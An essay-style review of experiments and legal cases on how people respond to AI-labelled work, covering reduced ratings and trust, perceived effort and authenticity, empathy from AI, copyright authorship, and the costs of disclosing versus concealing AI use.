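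Bellaiche and colleagues cite an experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues in which people were less biased against computer art after watching videos of robots physically making it. The videos may have made the art seem to have taken more effort, or a robot holding a brush may simply seem more like an artist.

An experiment could separate the effects of effort and authenticity by giving everyone the same AI-assisted story but telling them different things about the writer. Some readers would learn that the writer had worked on it with the AI model for ten minutes, others for a month. Within each group, half would learn that the story had happened to the writer, and half that the writer had made it up. If the month raised ratings even for the invented story, effort would matter apart from authenticity. If only the writer's own experience raised them, authenticity would be the better explanation.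 Until someone runs such a test, the safest reading is that an AI label makes work seem both less effortful and less authentic, and that no one knows how much each belief contributes to the lower ratings.

### What readers will pay

*AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested whether people who rate an AI-labelled story lower also want it less. The researchers told 654 Americans about Jason Brown, an acclaimed author. All of them then read the same story, written by GPT-4 in Brown's style, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Half believed that Brown had written it, and the others learned that ChatGPT had.

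The story stopped partway through. Participants then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text, to read the ending. The software drew an amount at random, and anyone whose limit was at least that high gave up that amount and read the ending. Because understating their limit could not lower the amount, participants did best by answering honestly.

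The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, with the largest drops for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. It made almost no difference to the price people would pay for the ending (0.2 cents less, or 1.1%), the work they would do (0.04 minutes less) or the time they spent reading. The 36.6% who said they would pay more for a human author's work rated the AI-labelled story half a standard deviation lower, but were willing to pay about the same for its ending.

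Abel and Johnson conclude that the bias people express may not predict well what they will pay, but their data don't rule out a modest effect on price. Across participants, each standard deviation increase in rating went with a 4.8-cent higher price. If the label's effect on ratings had carried over at that rate, people would have offered about 1.3 cents less for the AI story (0.28 × 4.8). Judging by the reported p-value, the margin of error on the label's price effect was roughly two cents either way, too wide to distinguish an effect of that size from none.

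The timing also matters, because a reader halfway through a story may pay to find out what happens even if they think little of the writing. A bookshop would care more about whether people choose to start an AI-labelled book. Raj and colleagues tested a similar choice in one experiment by offering 864 people another piece of writing if they gave up a 10-cent bonus. The label made no reliable difference to whether they did so, but in that experiment it didn't reliably lower the ordinary ratings either.

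### Advertisements and social media posts

An AI label seems to do more harm in advertising, where the work has only a moment to attract a click. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) describes experiments that compared visual advertisements by human experts with ones that AI had created or modified. Advertisements that AI created from scratch drew up to 19% more clicks than the experts' did, but telling consumers that AI had made an advertisement cut clicks by 31.5%. If both figures applied to the same advertisement, it would get about 18% fewer clicks than the human one (1.19 × 0.685 ≈ 0.82).

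Other research connects the loss to perceived effort. According to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, a 2026 paper by Patil and Rice, which combined data from Meta with experiments across eight studies, found that disclosing AI use in advertisements lowered click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. Without the starting rate, it is hard to say how large a loss that is. People took the disclosure as a sign that the advertisement was low-effort and the product probably poor. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advertisement stressed the efficiency of machines.

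The wording of an AI label affects how much harm it does. In *The Cost of Transparency*, Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026) found that labels on advertisements catch the eye early and draw attention away from the message, which gives a second reason for a fall in clicks. They also found that wording that suggests more automation does more damage to perceived authenticity. However, *More Than Saying “It's AI”* reports that explaining clearly what AI did makes the process more credible and attitudes to the advertisement more favourable.

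Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024), in *Made with AI*, compared responses to TikTok posts before and after the platform began to require disclosure of AI-generated content. The data cover 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and disclosure was associated with less engagement, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes, such as how widely TikTok showed the labelled posts, but the researchers also ran online experiments. In one result, described in Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, people saw more effort behind a post when its disclosure named Photoshop's neural filters than when it mentioned AI in general, and they then felt as connected to the creator as they did without a disclosure. This is some of the better evidence that perceived effort matters, because the researchers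 changed the label instead of relying on a correlation, although naming a familiar tool may also make the creator seem more honest.

*AI labels reduce social media engagement*, by Sørensen, describes studies at Copenhagen Business School in which the labels' effect was strongest for emotional content. Lim and colleagues found that the AI label lowered perceived effort as much for a playful clip as for a reflective one. If both results hold, perceived effort alone can't explain why emotional posts lose more engagement, and authenticity becomes a more plausible explanation.

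An AI label doesn't lower a work's value on every measure. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* reports on a study of short videos in which disclosure raised engagement but lowered perceived quality. People may click or comment on something because it is odd or annoying, so engagement isn't always a sign of approval.

### Summaries of car reviews

In the largest of these field experiments, the same label had opposite effects at two stages of one purchase. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly assigned 152,634 users of a car-selling website in Asia to seven groups between November 2024 and August 2025. The average car cost about $62,000. One group saw no summary of customer reviews. The other six saw a summary of either strengths and weaknesses or strengths alone, with an AI label, a human-editor label or no label.

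When the summary included weaknesses, users who saw the AI label made a dealer appointment for 2.97% of the cars they looked at, compared with 2.51% for users who saw no label. But they bought 38 cars, while a no-label group of similar size bought 70. The group that saw the human-editor label bought 97. When the summary gave only strengths, the AI label lowered appointments from 2.70% to 2.47% and left purchases almost unchanged (87 against 85).

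Choi and colleagues think that people trusted the AI summary more because they assumed it had processed a large number of reviews. In their view, the strengths it listed persuaded people to visit a car, and the weaknesses seemed too serious to ignore when it was time to pay. Both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, some users may have trusted the AI summary less and made an appointment to ask a person. The experiment recorded what people did, not what they believed, so it can't fully exclude this.

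Neither explanation has much to do with authenticity. Readers don't expect a summary of strangers' opinions to express its writer's feelings, so they mainly learn from the label how the information was put together. A finding about poems is a poor guide to what buyers will do in this setting. A company that judged the label by appointments alone would also have thought it a success.

### Real photographs that people take for AI

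In the experiments so far, researchers usually told people who had made the work. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in the University of Warwick working paper *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, also examined what people believed about who made it. They gave 2,870 British adults the same article from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. The article came with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image, each with or without a line stating its source. Participants then chose whether to sign up for the site's newsletter.

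Sign-ups ranged only from 36.5% to 39.3% across the four versions, and the experiment was large enough to rule out average effects bigger than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points. But Adena and colleagues found that the AI image raised sign-ups by about 10 points among people who were wrong about the image's origin and lowered them by about the same amount among people who were right.

The apparent reward for AI images that go unnoticed and the apparent penalty for those that people recognise are the same gap, between people who believe they saw a photograph and people who believe they saw an AI image. Among people who were wrong, those shown an AI image thought it was real, and those shown a real photograph thought it was AI-made. Among people who were right, these beliefs were reversed. Further analysis by Adena and colleagues supports this explanation. Among people who shared the same belief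 about the image, it made no systematic difference which one they had actually seen.

The researchers randomly assigned the images but not participants' beliefs about them. A reader who already distrusts a site may be quicker to suspect its pictures and would also be less likely to want its newsletter. Participants also gave their opinion of the image after deciding about the newsletter, so the decision may have influenced their opinion. To deal with these problems, Adena and colleagues used the randomly assigned AI label, which made people somewhat more likely to think the image was AI-made. They estimated that believing an image was AI-made lowered people's opinion of the site. The estimated effect on sign-ups was also negative but too imprecise to be sure of.

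Publishers can't avoid the problem just by using real photographs. When the agency's photograph had no credit, 47.2% of viewers said AI had made it, compared with 45.8% for the unlabelled AI image. Adding the photographer's credit lowered the figure only to 42.9%.

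## Whether someone meant it, and who answers for it

It is hard to separate effort from authenticity in experiments with stories and paintings, because people tend to judge the two together. The difference is easier to see in apologies. A press office can spend a week on a beautifully worded apology and convince nobody, while a friend's "sorry, I forgot" takes almost no effort and no skill but can work if the other person believes it.

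### Sincerity and commitment

*Sorries seem to have the harder words*, a 2025 paper on the language of apology, notes that apologies take little effort and are easy to fake, yet they have real effects. In an experiment by Ohbuchi and colleagues, a research assistant's mistakes caused participants to do badly on a task. They felt better and behaved less aggressively towards her if she apologised, even when she did so in private and their poor evaluation stood. Other studies found that an apology seems more sincere when the person apologising gives something up, for example by paying compensation. Effort matters here mainly as a sign that the person is sorry, since someone who isn't is less likely to make that sacrifice.

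The philosopher J. L. Austin noted that a person who promises something with no intention of doing it has still promised. That promise binds the person who made it, whereas an apology that nobody meant fails at most of what an apology is for. A promise therefore depends less on what the speaker felt than on whether someone can be held to it.

Chatbots raise both problems. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, acknowledges the objection that a chatbot's output may not be an apology, and instead studies messages that users can easily imagine to be apologies. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of the research, reports the stronger argument that an AI system misleads people by apologising, because apologising implies human consciousness and emotion. This argument is most convincing when the recipient cares about regret, but a customer with a wrong bill may only want the company to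 admit the mistake and fix it.

Commitment is easier to supply, because a company can take it on. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. Nobody at Air Canada had intended to offer him the discount, but the airline was still responsible for the information on its website.

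### The same comfort from a person or a machine

Emotional support is a good test of whether people care that a message was sincerely meant, because a kind message offers little besides kindness. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had people describe a complex situation they were dealing with and then gave them a reply. The researchers separately varied who wrote the reply (an AI system or an untrained person) and who the recipient was told had written it.

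AI-written replies made people feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. The two effects were similar in size, according to the University of Southern California's account (2024), so when replies were honestly labeled, people felt about as heard by AI as by a human. A study that used only honest labels would have missed both effects.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI system wrote every reply, but some participants believed that a person had written theirs. These participants rated the reply as more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading it. The more they suspected that the supposed human had used AI, the less empathic they found the reply.

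In the first of these studies, 725 people described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds while they believed either an AI system or another participant was writing to them. Labeling the reply as AI or human had an effect of d = 0.34, between small and medium. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated the study for a Stanford class with a newer model and found d = 0.47. That analysis included only 272 of the 348 people recruited, mostly because 66 had failed an attention check, so its estimate is rough and compatible with the original result.

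The qualities that suffer help show whether the drop reflects a missing intention. Rubin and colleagues found that replies emphasising shared feeling and care drove the effect. In Zhao's data, the label clearly lowered ratings of shared feeling and of the wish to help, while the drop for understanding was smaller and could have been due to chance. This pattern would fit people thinking that a machine can understand a problem but can't care about it.

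Other evidence suggests a more general distrust of AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), people rated medical advice as more empathic when they believed a human had written it than when they believed an AI had (d = 0.27). They also rated it as more reliable, by almost the same amount (d = 0.28), and reliability has little to do with whether anyone meant well. Advice credited to a human working with AI was rated no higher than advice credited to AI alone. The lack of intention probably explains part of the penalty for comfort from AI, and a lower opinion of AI in general explains some of the rest.

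### Choosing a source

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked people to imagine painful events, such as arriving to visit a father who had died in his sleep. After each one, participants chose whether to draw a reply from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI", and the labels were true. They chose the human deck 57.1% of the time in the first study, 57.8% in the second and 62.1% in the third, which also included happy events.

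Participants then rated the AI replies higher. In the first study, the gap was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale, and participants also thought more effort had gone into the AI replies. An AI label normally makes work seem less effortful, but here the texts themselves differed, and undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. In the third study, where crisis responders and other writers chosen for their empathy wrote the human replies, the ratings gap shrank to about 0.2 points.

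Participants had up to 20 rounds to discover that they liked the AI replies better, so ignorance can't easily explain why they kept choosing the human deck. Some may have wanted a person to have thought about them, even if that person wrote less well. The preference for the human deck was mild, though, and in the first study a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. Participants also rated only replies from the deck they had just picked, so someone who chose the AI deck for a particular event may already have expected to like the answer. *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, concludes that people prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it.

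Having nobody behind the message can also be an advantage. Raveendhran and Foulk (*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, 2026) asked 600 working Americans to imagine arriving late at a bookshop job and played them a recording of a rude supervisor. Everyone then heard the same supportive message, credited to either a coworker or an AI system. Those who thought it came from AI were less afraid of being judged (3.00 out of 5, against 3.45) and less anxious (3.19, against 3.73). A second study with 1,099 people found a similar gap when the human was a stranger on a support hotline.

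Raveendhran and Foulk attribute this to what people expect of a machine. In a pilot study, participants thought humans were far more capable of empathy than AI, and also far more likely to form a bad impression of someone. The two experiments date from 2021, before ChatGPT, but a later study found the same pattern when people discussed a real bad encounter live with an AI system or a person. The first two experiments didn't include a group that received no support, so they can't show whether the AI message calmed people or the human one made them more nervous. The method also covers only minor slights and how people felt immediately afterwards.

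These findings don't show whether people are right to want a human. The Association for Psychological Science's magazine article *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* gives one reason to think they are. A friend who sits through a difficult conversation chooses to spend time and emotional energy, and that choice is some evidence of whether the friend will help next time. A chatbot's reply involves no such sacrifice, so it provides no such evidence, however well it is worded.

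*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a 2024 reply to sceptics about AI empathy, argues that the value of empathy can't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is good for a child who doubts it, and therapy can help people who distrust therapists. So people's lower ratings of AI comfort don't prove that it is worth less. But the parent example can also support the sceptics. The parent's empathy is valuable partly because the parent cares, and most researchers in this field assume that AI systems don't.

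### The argument that AI work has no author

Some people conclude that work by an AI system has no author. They hold that an author is someone who means the work to express or do something, and that an AI system means nothing by what it produces. The user does mean something, but in their view a one-line prompt determines too little of the result to make the user the author.

A president who delivers a ghostwritten speech may not have intended any particular sentence until a staff member handed it over, which is hard to square with the claim that an author must have meant the work. The president could be said to come to mean the words by choosing to say them. If so, people can also adopt words that a machine has written. In *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), a study of how people use AI for romantic messages, the most common description of the practice was a kind of translation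 that put the sender's existing feelings into words. Someone who reads such a draft, recognises the feeling and sends it has meant it in much the same way as someone who signs a printed condolence card, but someone who sends it unread has not.

Whether an AI system means what it writes depends on what meaning something requires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as having them is a good way to predict what it does. By that standard, a language model that picks details to make a story's ending sad intends the ending to be sad. This may be enough for a story, where the question is why a detail is there, but it isn't enough for an apology, which is supposed to express regret. The psychologist Mark Thornton suggests looking for the missing feeling in the training data. He calls AI empathy a synthesis of human empathy, because models learn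 from millions of people comforting one another. Those people meant what they wrote, but they weren't writing to the person now reading the reply.

Even a system with intentions would not automatically be the author. In Peter Paul Rubens's Antwerp workshop, pupils painted large parts of many pictures. The pupils had intentions, but buyers wanted a Rubens, and he took the credit for the design and the final touches. Careful buyers asked how much of a picture he had painted as well as whose name it carried. In a letter of 1618 offering paintings to the English diplomat Dudley Carleton, Rubens distinguished works entirely by his own hand from ones that pupils had begun and he had retouched.

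Readymades, ordinary objects that an artist presents as art, are a possible counterexample to the claim that a prompt contributes too little to make someone an author. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp submitted a urinal, signed "R. Mutt", to an exhibition in New York. A magazine he helped to produce defended it by saying that it did not matter whether Mr Mutt had made the fountain, because "He CHOSE it." If choosing one object can be enough, choosing one image out of two hundred might be too. But Duchamp's authorship covered presenting the urinal as art and did not extend to its design. By analogy, a person who exhibits an unaltered AI image can be the author of the decision to show it without being the author of its composition.

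In *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, Dolese (2026) describes expert prompting as a skill in which the user keeps refining an intention in response to what the model returns. Someone who works this way for a week and repaints parts of the result has decided much more of the picture than someone who typed a sentence and kept the first output. The argument that the work has no author is strongest in the second case, and claims about "AI art" in general obscure this difference.

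### What copyright law rewards

American copyright law requires creativity for authorship, and effort alone is not enough. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), a Kansas telephone company sued a publisher that had copied listings from its directory. Collecting the names and numbers had taken effort, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that effort alone does not earn a copyright. A work must be original, meaning that its author created it independently and with at least a little creativity, and an alphabetical list of subscribers did not qualify.

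In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), a printing company that had sold copies of Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde argued that a photograph has no author because it mechanically records what is in front of the camera. The Court disagreed because Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light to produce a picture he already had in mind. It did not decide whether an ordinary photograph, taken without such preparation, would also have an author.

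The US Copyright Office applied both ideas to AI in a January 2025 report. It concluded that prompts alone do not give users of current systems enough control to make them the authors of the output. One of its examples was a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, size or pose, or mention the human hand that appeared holding the newspaper. The Office took the same view of prompts revised many times, because the user is still choosing among results the system has determined and, as in *Feist*, the time spent doesn't count.

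The U.S. Copyright Office still accepts copyright in a person's own text or drawings that remain visible in AI output, in their creative changes to the output, and in their creative arrangement of AI-made pieces. It also said its view of prompts could change if future systems gave users much closer control. Jason Allen, who says he used at least 624 prompts to make an image that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, sued in 2024 after the Office refused to register it. His lawsuit concerns how much a user must do to become an author.

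In 2018, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025. The court reasoned that the Copyright Act bases the length of protection on the author's lifetime, lets rights pass to the author's heirs, and refers to an author's signature and intentions, none of which fits a machine. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the system, but the court declined to consider this because he had not pursued it before the Office. In March 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal, which leaves the ruling in place but doesn't mean that the Supreme Court endorsed its reasoning.

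Copyright protects creative choices, whether or not they are sincere. A poet can own a love poem without feeling any love, and a heartfelt "I'm sorry for your loss" is too short and ordinary for anyone to own. An employer counts as the legal author of work that employees produce as part of their jobs, even if the employer created none of it. People can also be responsible for text that nobody owns. For example, a newspaper can face a libel claim for printing a false and damaging AI-written story about someone.

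### Feeling like an author, getting credit and answering for the work

Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Owning what one did not make*, distinguish between feeling that a work is one's own, feeling that one brought it about, receiving public credit for it, and having to answer for it. These usually go together when one person writes a poem by hand. Delegation separates them, and did so long before AI. A manager who approves an email that a secretary drafted is responsible for sending it but did not write it. A carpenter may feel that a building is partly theirs while the architect gets the credit.

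The feeling of authorship is an unreliable guide to who did the work. Preston and Wegner (2007), in *The Eureka Error*, had 26 Harvard students take turns solving anagrams with a partner while squeezing a handgrip whenever a red dot appeared. When students had squeezed the grip during a partner's anagram and relaxed as the answer appeared, they claimed in a surprise memory test to have solved it themselves 10.5% of the time, compared with 2.8% to 6.2% for other patterns of squeezing. The squeezing had nothing to do with the anagrams, but it imitated the feeling of struggling with a problem and then solving it. Using an image generator can feel similar, since a user struggles with the wording and then gets a good picture. Nobody in the experiment used AI, so the comparison is a guess, but it is a reason for caution when people say an AI picture feels like theirs because they worked hard on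 it.

Hong and colleagues cite research in which users felt little ownership of text that AI had generated for them but still declared themselves its authors. Hong and colleagues call the gap between a claimed role and the contribution behind it an authorship legitimation deficit. Whether there is a deficit depends on the role claimed. A designer who picks an AI illustration for a magazine may have no good claim to be its sole creator but a good claim to be its art editor. The researchers expect people to drop or qualify an inflated claim more readily when their income doesn't depend on it. Their paper is a conceptual analysis, so this prediction still needs testing.

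Credit also depends on the audience. Dolese argues that people value art by reconstructing how a person got from an intention to the finished piece. They may admire an AI image but be unable to reconstruct that process, so they tend to see the prompter as a curator who selected the picture rather than its maker. Presenting AI as a tool or a collaborator makes the process easier to reconstruct. Dolese's account is also a theory, but it fits the finding that readers and viewers often give AI-assisted work less credit than work by a person alone.

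In Hong and colleagues' account, responsibility depends largely on who knew what was in the work and had the authority to release it, so a person can owe an explanation for a text they neither wrote nor feel attached to. They predict that handing work to an AI system instead of another person will reduce a person's credit more than their blame. A manager who publishes an excellent AI-written report might then get little praise for it, but would get most of the blame if it contained invented figures. How fair that is when the person had little chance of catching the error is a question about human oversight.

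Medical journals include this kind of responsibility in their definition of an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, requires every author to have contributed substantially to the research, drafted or critically revised the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for it. In 2023 the committee added that chatbots should not be listed as authors, because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy and integrity. A scientist who has a chatbot write the first draft can still be an author by doing the research, revising the draft, and approving and answering for the final version. A colleague who spent months in the laboratory but took no part in the manuscript does not meet the requirements.

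## Trust in people who say they used AI

Readers may think less of a scientist who says a chatbot wrote the first draft of a paper, even if they think no less of the paper. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, cites an experiment by Rae in which an AI label did not change how much people trusted the quality of a text but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working.

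A low rating for an AI-labelled picture affects only that picture. But trust is an expectation about what a person will do next, so colleagues who lose trust in someone over an AI-written email may hesitate to rely on that person for other work too.

### Thirteen experiments on disclosure

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In every one, people who disclosed using AI earned less trust than people who did not. The experiments covered teachers, job applicants, analysts, designers and investment funds, among others. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives the size of three of the drops. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI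 use, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed it 20% less.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the same gap gives a different percentage on a scale that starts at 0 than on one that starts at 1. In a later experiment by the same researchers, a 15% drop corresponded to d = 0.46, close to a medium effect.

Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Glessmer (2025), a university teacher who summarised Schilke and Reimann's paper on her blog, adds that students trusted a teacher who used AI for grading less than one who used a teaching assistant. Delegating the grading therefore does not fully explain the loss. People also trusted an AI system working alone more than a person who used AI for the same task, which doubts about the AI's accuracy do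 not easily explain. Schilke and Reimann suggest that sharing the work with AI makes the person's role unclear.

Trust fell most when someone else revealed the AI use, for example after running the work through an AI detector. People who admit to using AI may get some credit for honesty, but in these experiments admitting it still lowered trust overall.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure can instead increase trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers of research abstracts speculated about who had written them when they saw no disclosure. A disclosure ended the speculation and made the abstract seem more trustworthy. This result may differ from the earlier one because it concerns trust in a text rather than in a person.

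### From disclosure to distrust

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), the same researchers, Schilke and Reimann, propose that the loss of trust starts with legitimacy, the sense that someone's conduct is proper. Suppose a human resources manager says that she uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Her conduct seems less typical, because people expect a manager to read the applications herself. They look at her more closely and begin to doubt that she is committed to her job and that her decisions are authentically her own. Both doubts lower their trust in her.

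Schilke and Reimann put this example to 130 Americans, and the 76 who had concerns about whether it was socially appropriate explained them in writing. Some thought the practice was unusual, some that the manager was "taking the easy route", and some that it was insincere. These objections match the three parts of the theory, but the questions encouraged such answers. For example, the question about morality defined moral conduct as right and sincere, so answers about sincerity were likely. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that people might raise different concerns without prompting.

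They then tested the chain in an experiment with 94 people, who imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing a coworker. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol, with no mention of AI. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, and the disclosure also lowered ratings of how typical, committed and authentic he seemed. A replication with the same design found the same pattern.

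Because participants were randomly assigned, we know that the disclosure lowered trust and each of the three ratings. The order of the links rests on mediation analysis and is much less certain. When Schilke and Reimann analysed the three beliefs separately, typicality accounted for a loss of 0.37 points of trust, authenticity for 0.52 and commitment for 0.63. These add up to more than three times the actual drop of 0.43, so they can't all be separate causes. The same was true of the five beliefs that Raj and colleagues tested. Schilke and Reimann say that their design can't establish whether seeming atypical causes the other doubts.

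A stronger test would change participants' beliefs directly, for example by telling some that every director in the industry drafts such letters with ChatGPT, and others that this director spent an hour rewriting the draft.

### Where effort enters trust

The effort heuristic starts to affect trust between people at the commitment step of this chain. Schilke and Reimann define commitment as dedication to a job and a sense of responsibility for it, with effort and responsibility as its main components. In their account, effort is a costly signal that someone will look after the interests of those who depend on them. More hours of work, which suggested a better poem in the poem experiment, here suggest a more dependable person.

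People can lose trust in someone who used AI even if the AI's work is faultless. Coworkers who learn that a director used AI to write a clear, polite dismissal letter might reasonably wonder how much thought he would give to their own jobs. In the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, the psychologist Jim Everett describes research with Claessens and Veitch in which people who used AI for social tasks lost standing because they made less effort and seemed to care less about what the task represents. Using AI to write code or organise a schedule drew far less criticism.

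Employees seem to expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 people. In the first, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone about using it.

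In the second experiment, 1,215 people rated employees who had received help from AI, help from a coworker or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference. Help from a coworker also saves effort, so saved effort alone doesn't explain the harsher ratings of AI users. Observers may think that AI does more of the work than a coworker does, or they may see asking a coworker as ordinary.

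In Dolan's *People who use AI may pay a social price* (2025), Reif cautions that the raters were forming a first impression of strangers. Someone whose colleagues have watched them work hard for years might lose much less by using AI.

Dislike of AI users can also affect what people do. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, asked people to count emojis in five pictures, and let some of them look up an AI model's answer, which was always correct. They then gave 491 British adults 40 pence each and let them spend some of it to destroy the £1 bonus of someone who had done the counting. Each penny spent destroyed five pence of the bonus, and the spender gained nothing.

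On average, participants destroyed about 10% of the bonuses of people who had no access to AI and 36% of the bonuses of those who had used it for all five pictures. Everyone they judged had counted every picture correctly, so poor work can't explain the difference. Punishments varied a lot, and half of the participants destroyed 20% or less of the heaviest users' bonuses. Participants also judged every level of use, from none to all five pictures, which invited them to scale their punishments. Counting emojis has little point except as a test of effort, so using AI for it may look more like cheating than using AI to draft a report would.

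### Whether the penalty shrinks as AI use spreads

If disclosing AI use lowers trust because AI use seems unusual, the effect should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. Schilke and Reimann's theory predicts this, but their 2025 experiments give it little support. Trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear.

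Other researchers have found larger differences between people who use AI and people who don't. In Reif and colleagues' third experiment, 1,718 people chose whom to hire for a task, knowing that their own pay depended on the candidate's performance. Those who never used AI tended to choose candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users preferred candidates who used it every day. In a fourth experiment, the penalty for using AI disappeared for digital tasks that suited it, such as sending personalised emails. Niszczota and Grützner also found that as another person's AI use rose, regular AI users increased their punishments less than other participants did.

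*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which engineers at a large Chinese technology company reviewed identical code. They rated its author 9% less competent if they believed the author had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older authors. Reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves penalized the author (d = −0.46), while those who had adopted it barely did (d = −0.02).

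*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 447 engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how competent the author seemed (d = −0.07), and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company. The same engineers rated identical code lower when its author had a junior title, so labels could still affect their judgments.

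This is the best evidence so far that the penalty can disappear where AI use is normal, but there are other possible explanations. The disclosure was part of a short message accompanying the code, and Butler and colleagues did not check whether each engineer had noticed it. At least some had, since reviewers mentioned AI in 12% of their feedback on code with the disclosure and 3% of their feedback on code without it. People also already criticise AI use less in technical work such as code, so the result is weak evidence about how they would react to AI use in a condolence letter.

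Comparing users with non-users can't show that using AI changes people's minds, because people who already approve of it may be the first to adopt it. If so, the penalty could last longer than the comparison suggests, because later adopters may keep their objections. Younger people aren't always more tolerant, either. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictional family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and the effect was stronger among younger participants.

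### When concealing AI use pays

A person who has used AI can disclose it or keep quiet and risk exposure. Suppose that disclosing costs 1 unit of trust and that exposure by someone else costs 2. The experiments show that exposure costs more, but the exact figures here are only for illustration. If the chance of exposure is q, the expected costs are

disclosing: 1

concealing: 2 × q

Concealing AI use has a smaller expected loss than disclosing it whenever q, the chance of exposure, is below one half. Someone who puts that chance at 20% expects to lose 0.4 units by keeping quiet and 1 by disclosing. More generally, concealment has the smaller expected loss when the chance of exposure is below the loss from disclosure divided by the loss from exposure.

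In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that disclosing AI use may be the better policy, because being exposed is the worst outcome. That follows only if exposure is likely enough, which it may be for someone who uses AI regularly. If each concealed use carries a 10% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure passes 50% at the seventh use (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%). A single disclosure at the start would then have done less damage to trust, provided that it reduced trust only once.

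Keeping quiet about AI use may also reduce trust if people suspect that everyone uses AI. If silence without exposure loses half a unit of trust, concealment preserves more trust than disclosure only when the chance of exposure is below one third. Denying AI use can also backfire. In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, people who reported that they had not used the AI lost 11.5% of their bonus, compared with 9.7% for people whose records showed they had not. The gap is small, but it means that honest people lost money because others could lie.

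The calculation assumes that people care only about how much others trust them. Many will disclose because they think hiding AI use is wrong. But if disclosure is voluntary, these people lose trust that less scrupulous colleagues keep, and readers can't assume that work without a disclosure was done without AI. The people who disclose will tend to be those who expect to be found out, whose audience doesn't mind, or who put honesty first.

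Economics papers show how incomplete voluntary disclosure of AI use can be. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, examined working papers from 24 series and found that the share disclosing AI use rose from almost none in early 2023 to about one in five in the second half of 2026. Of the papers whose introductions a detector classed as resembling AI writing, only about one in eight disclosed any use. A missing disclosure doesn't necessarily mean concealment, since the detector can be wrong and an economist may think light editing doesn't need to be disclosed.

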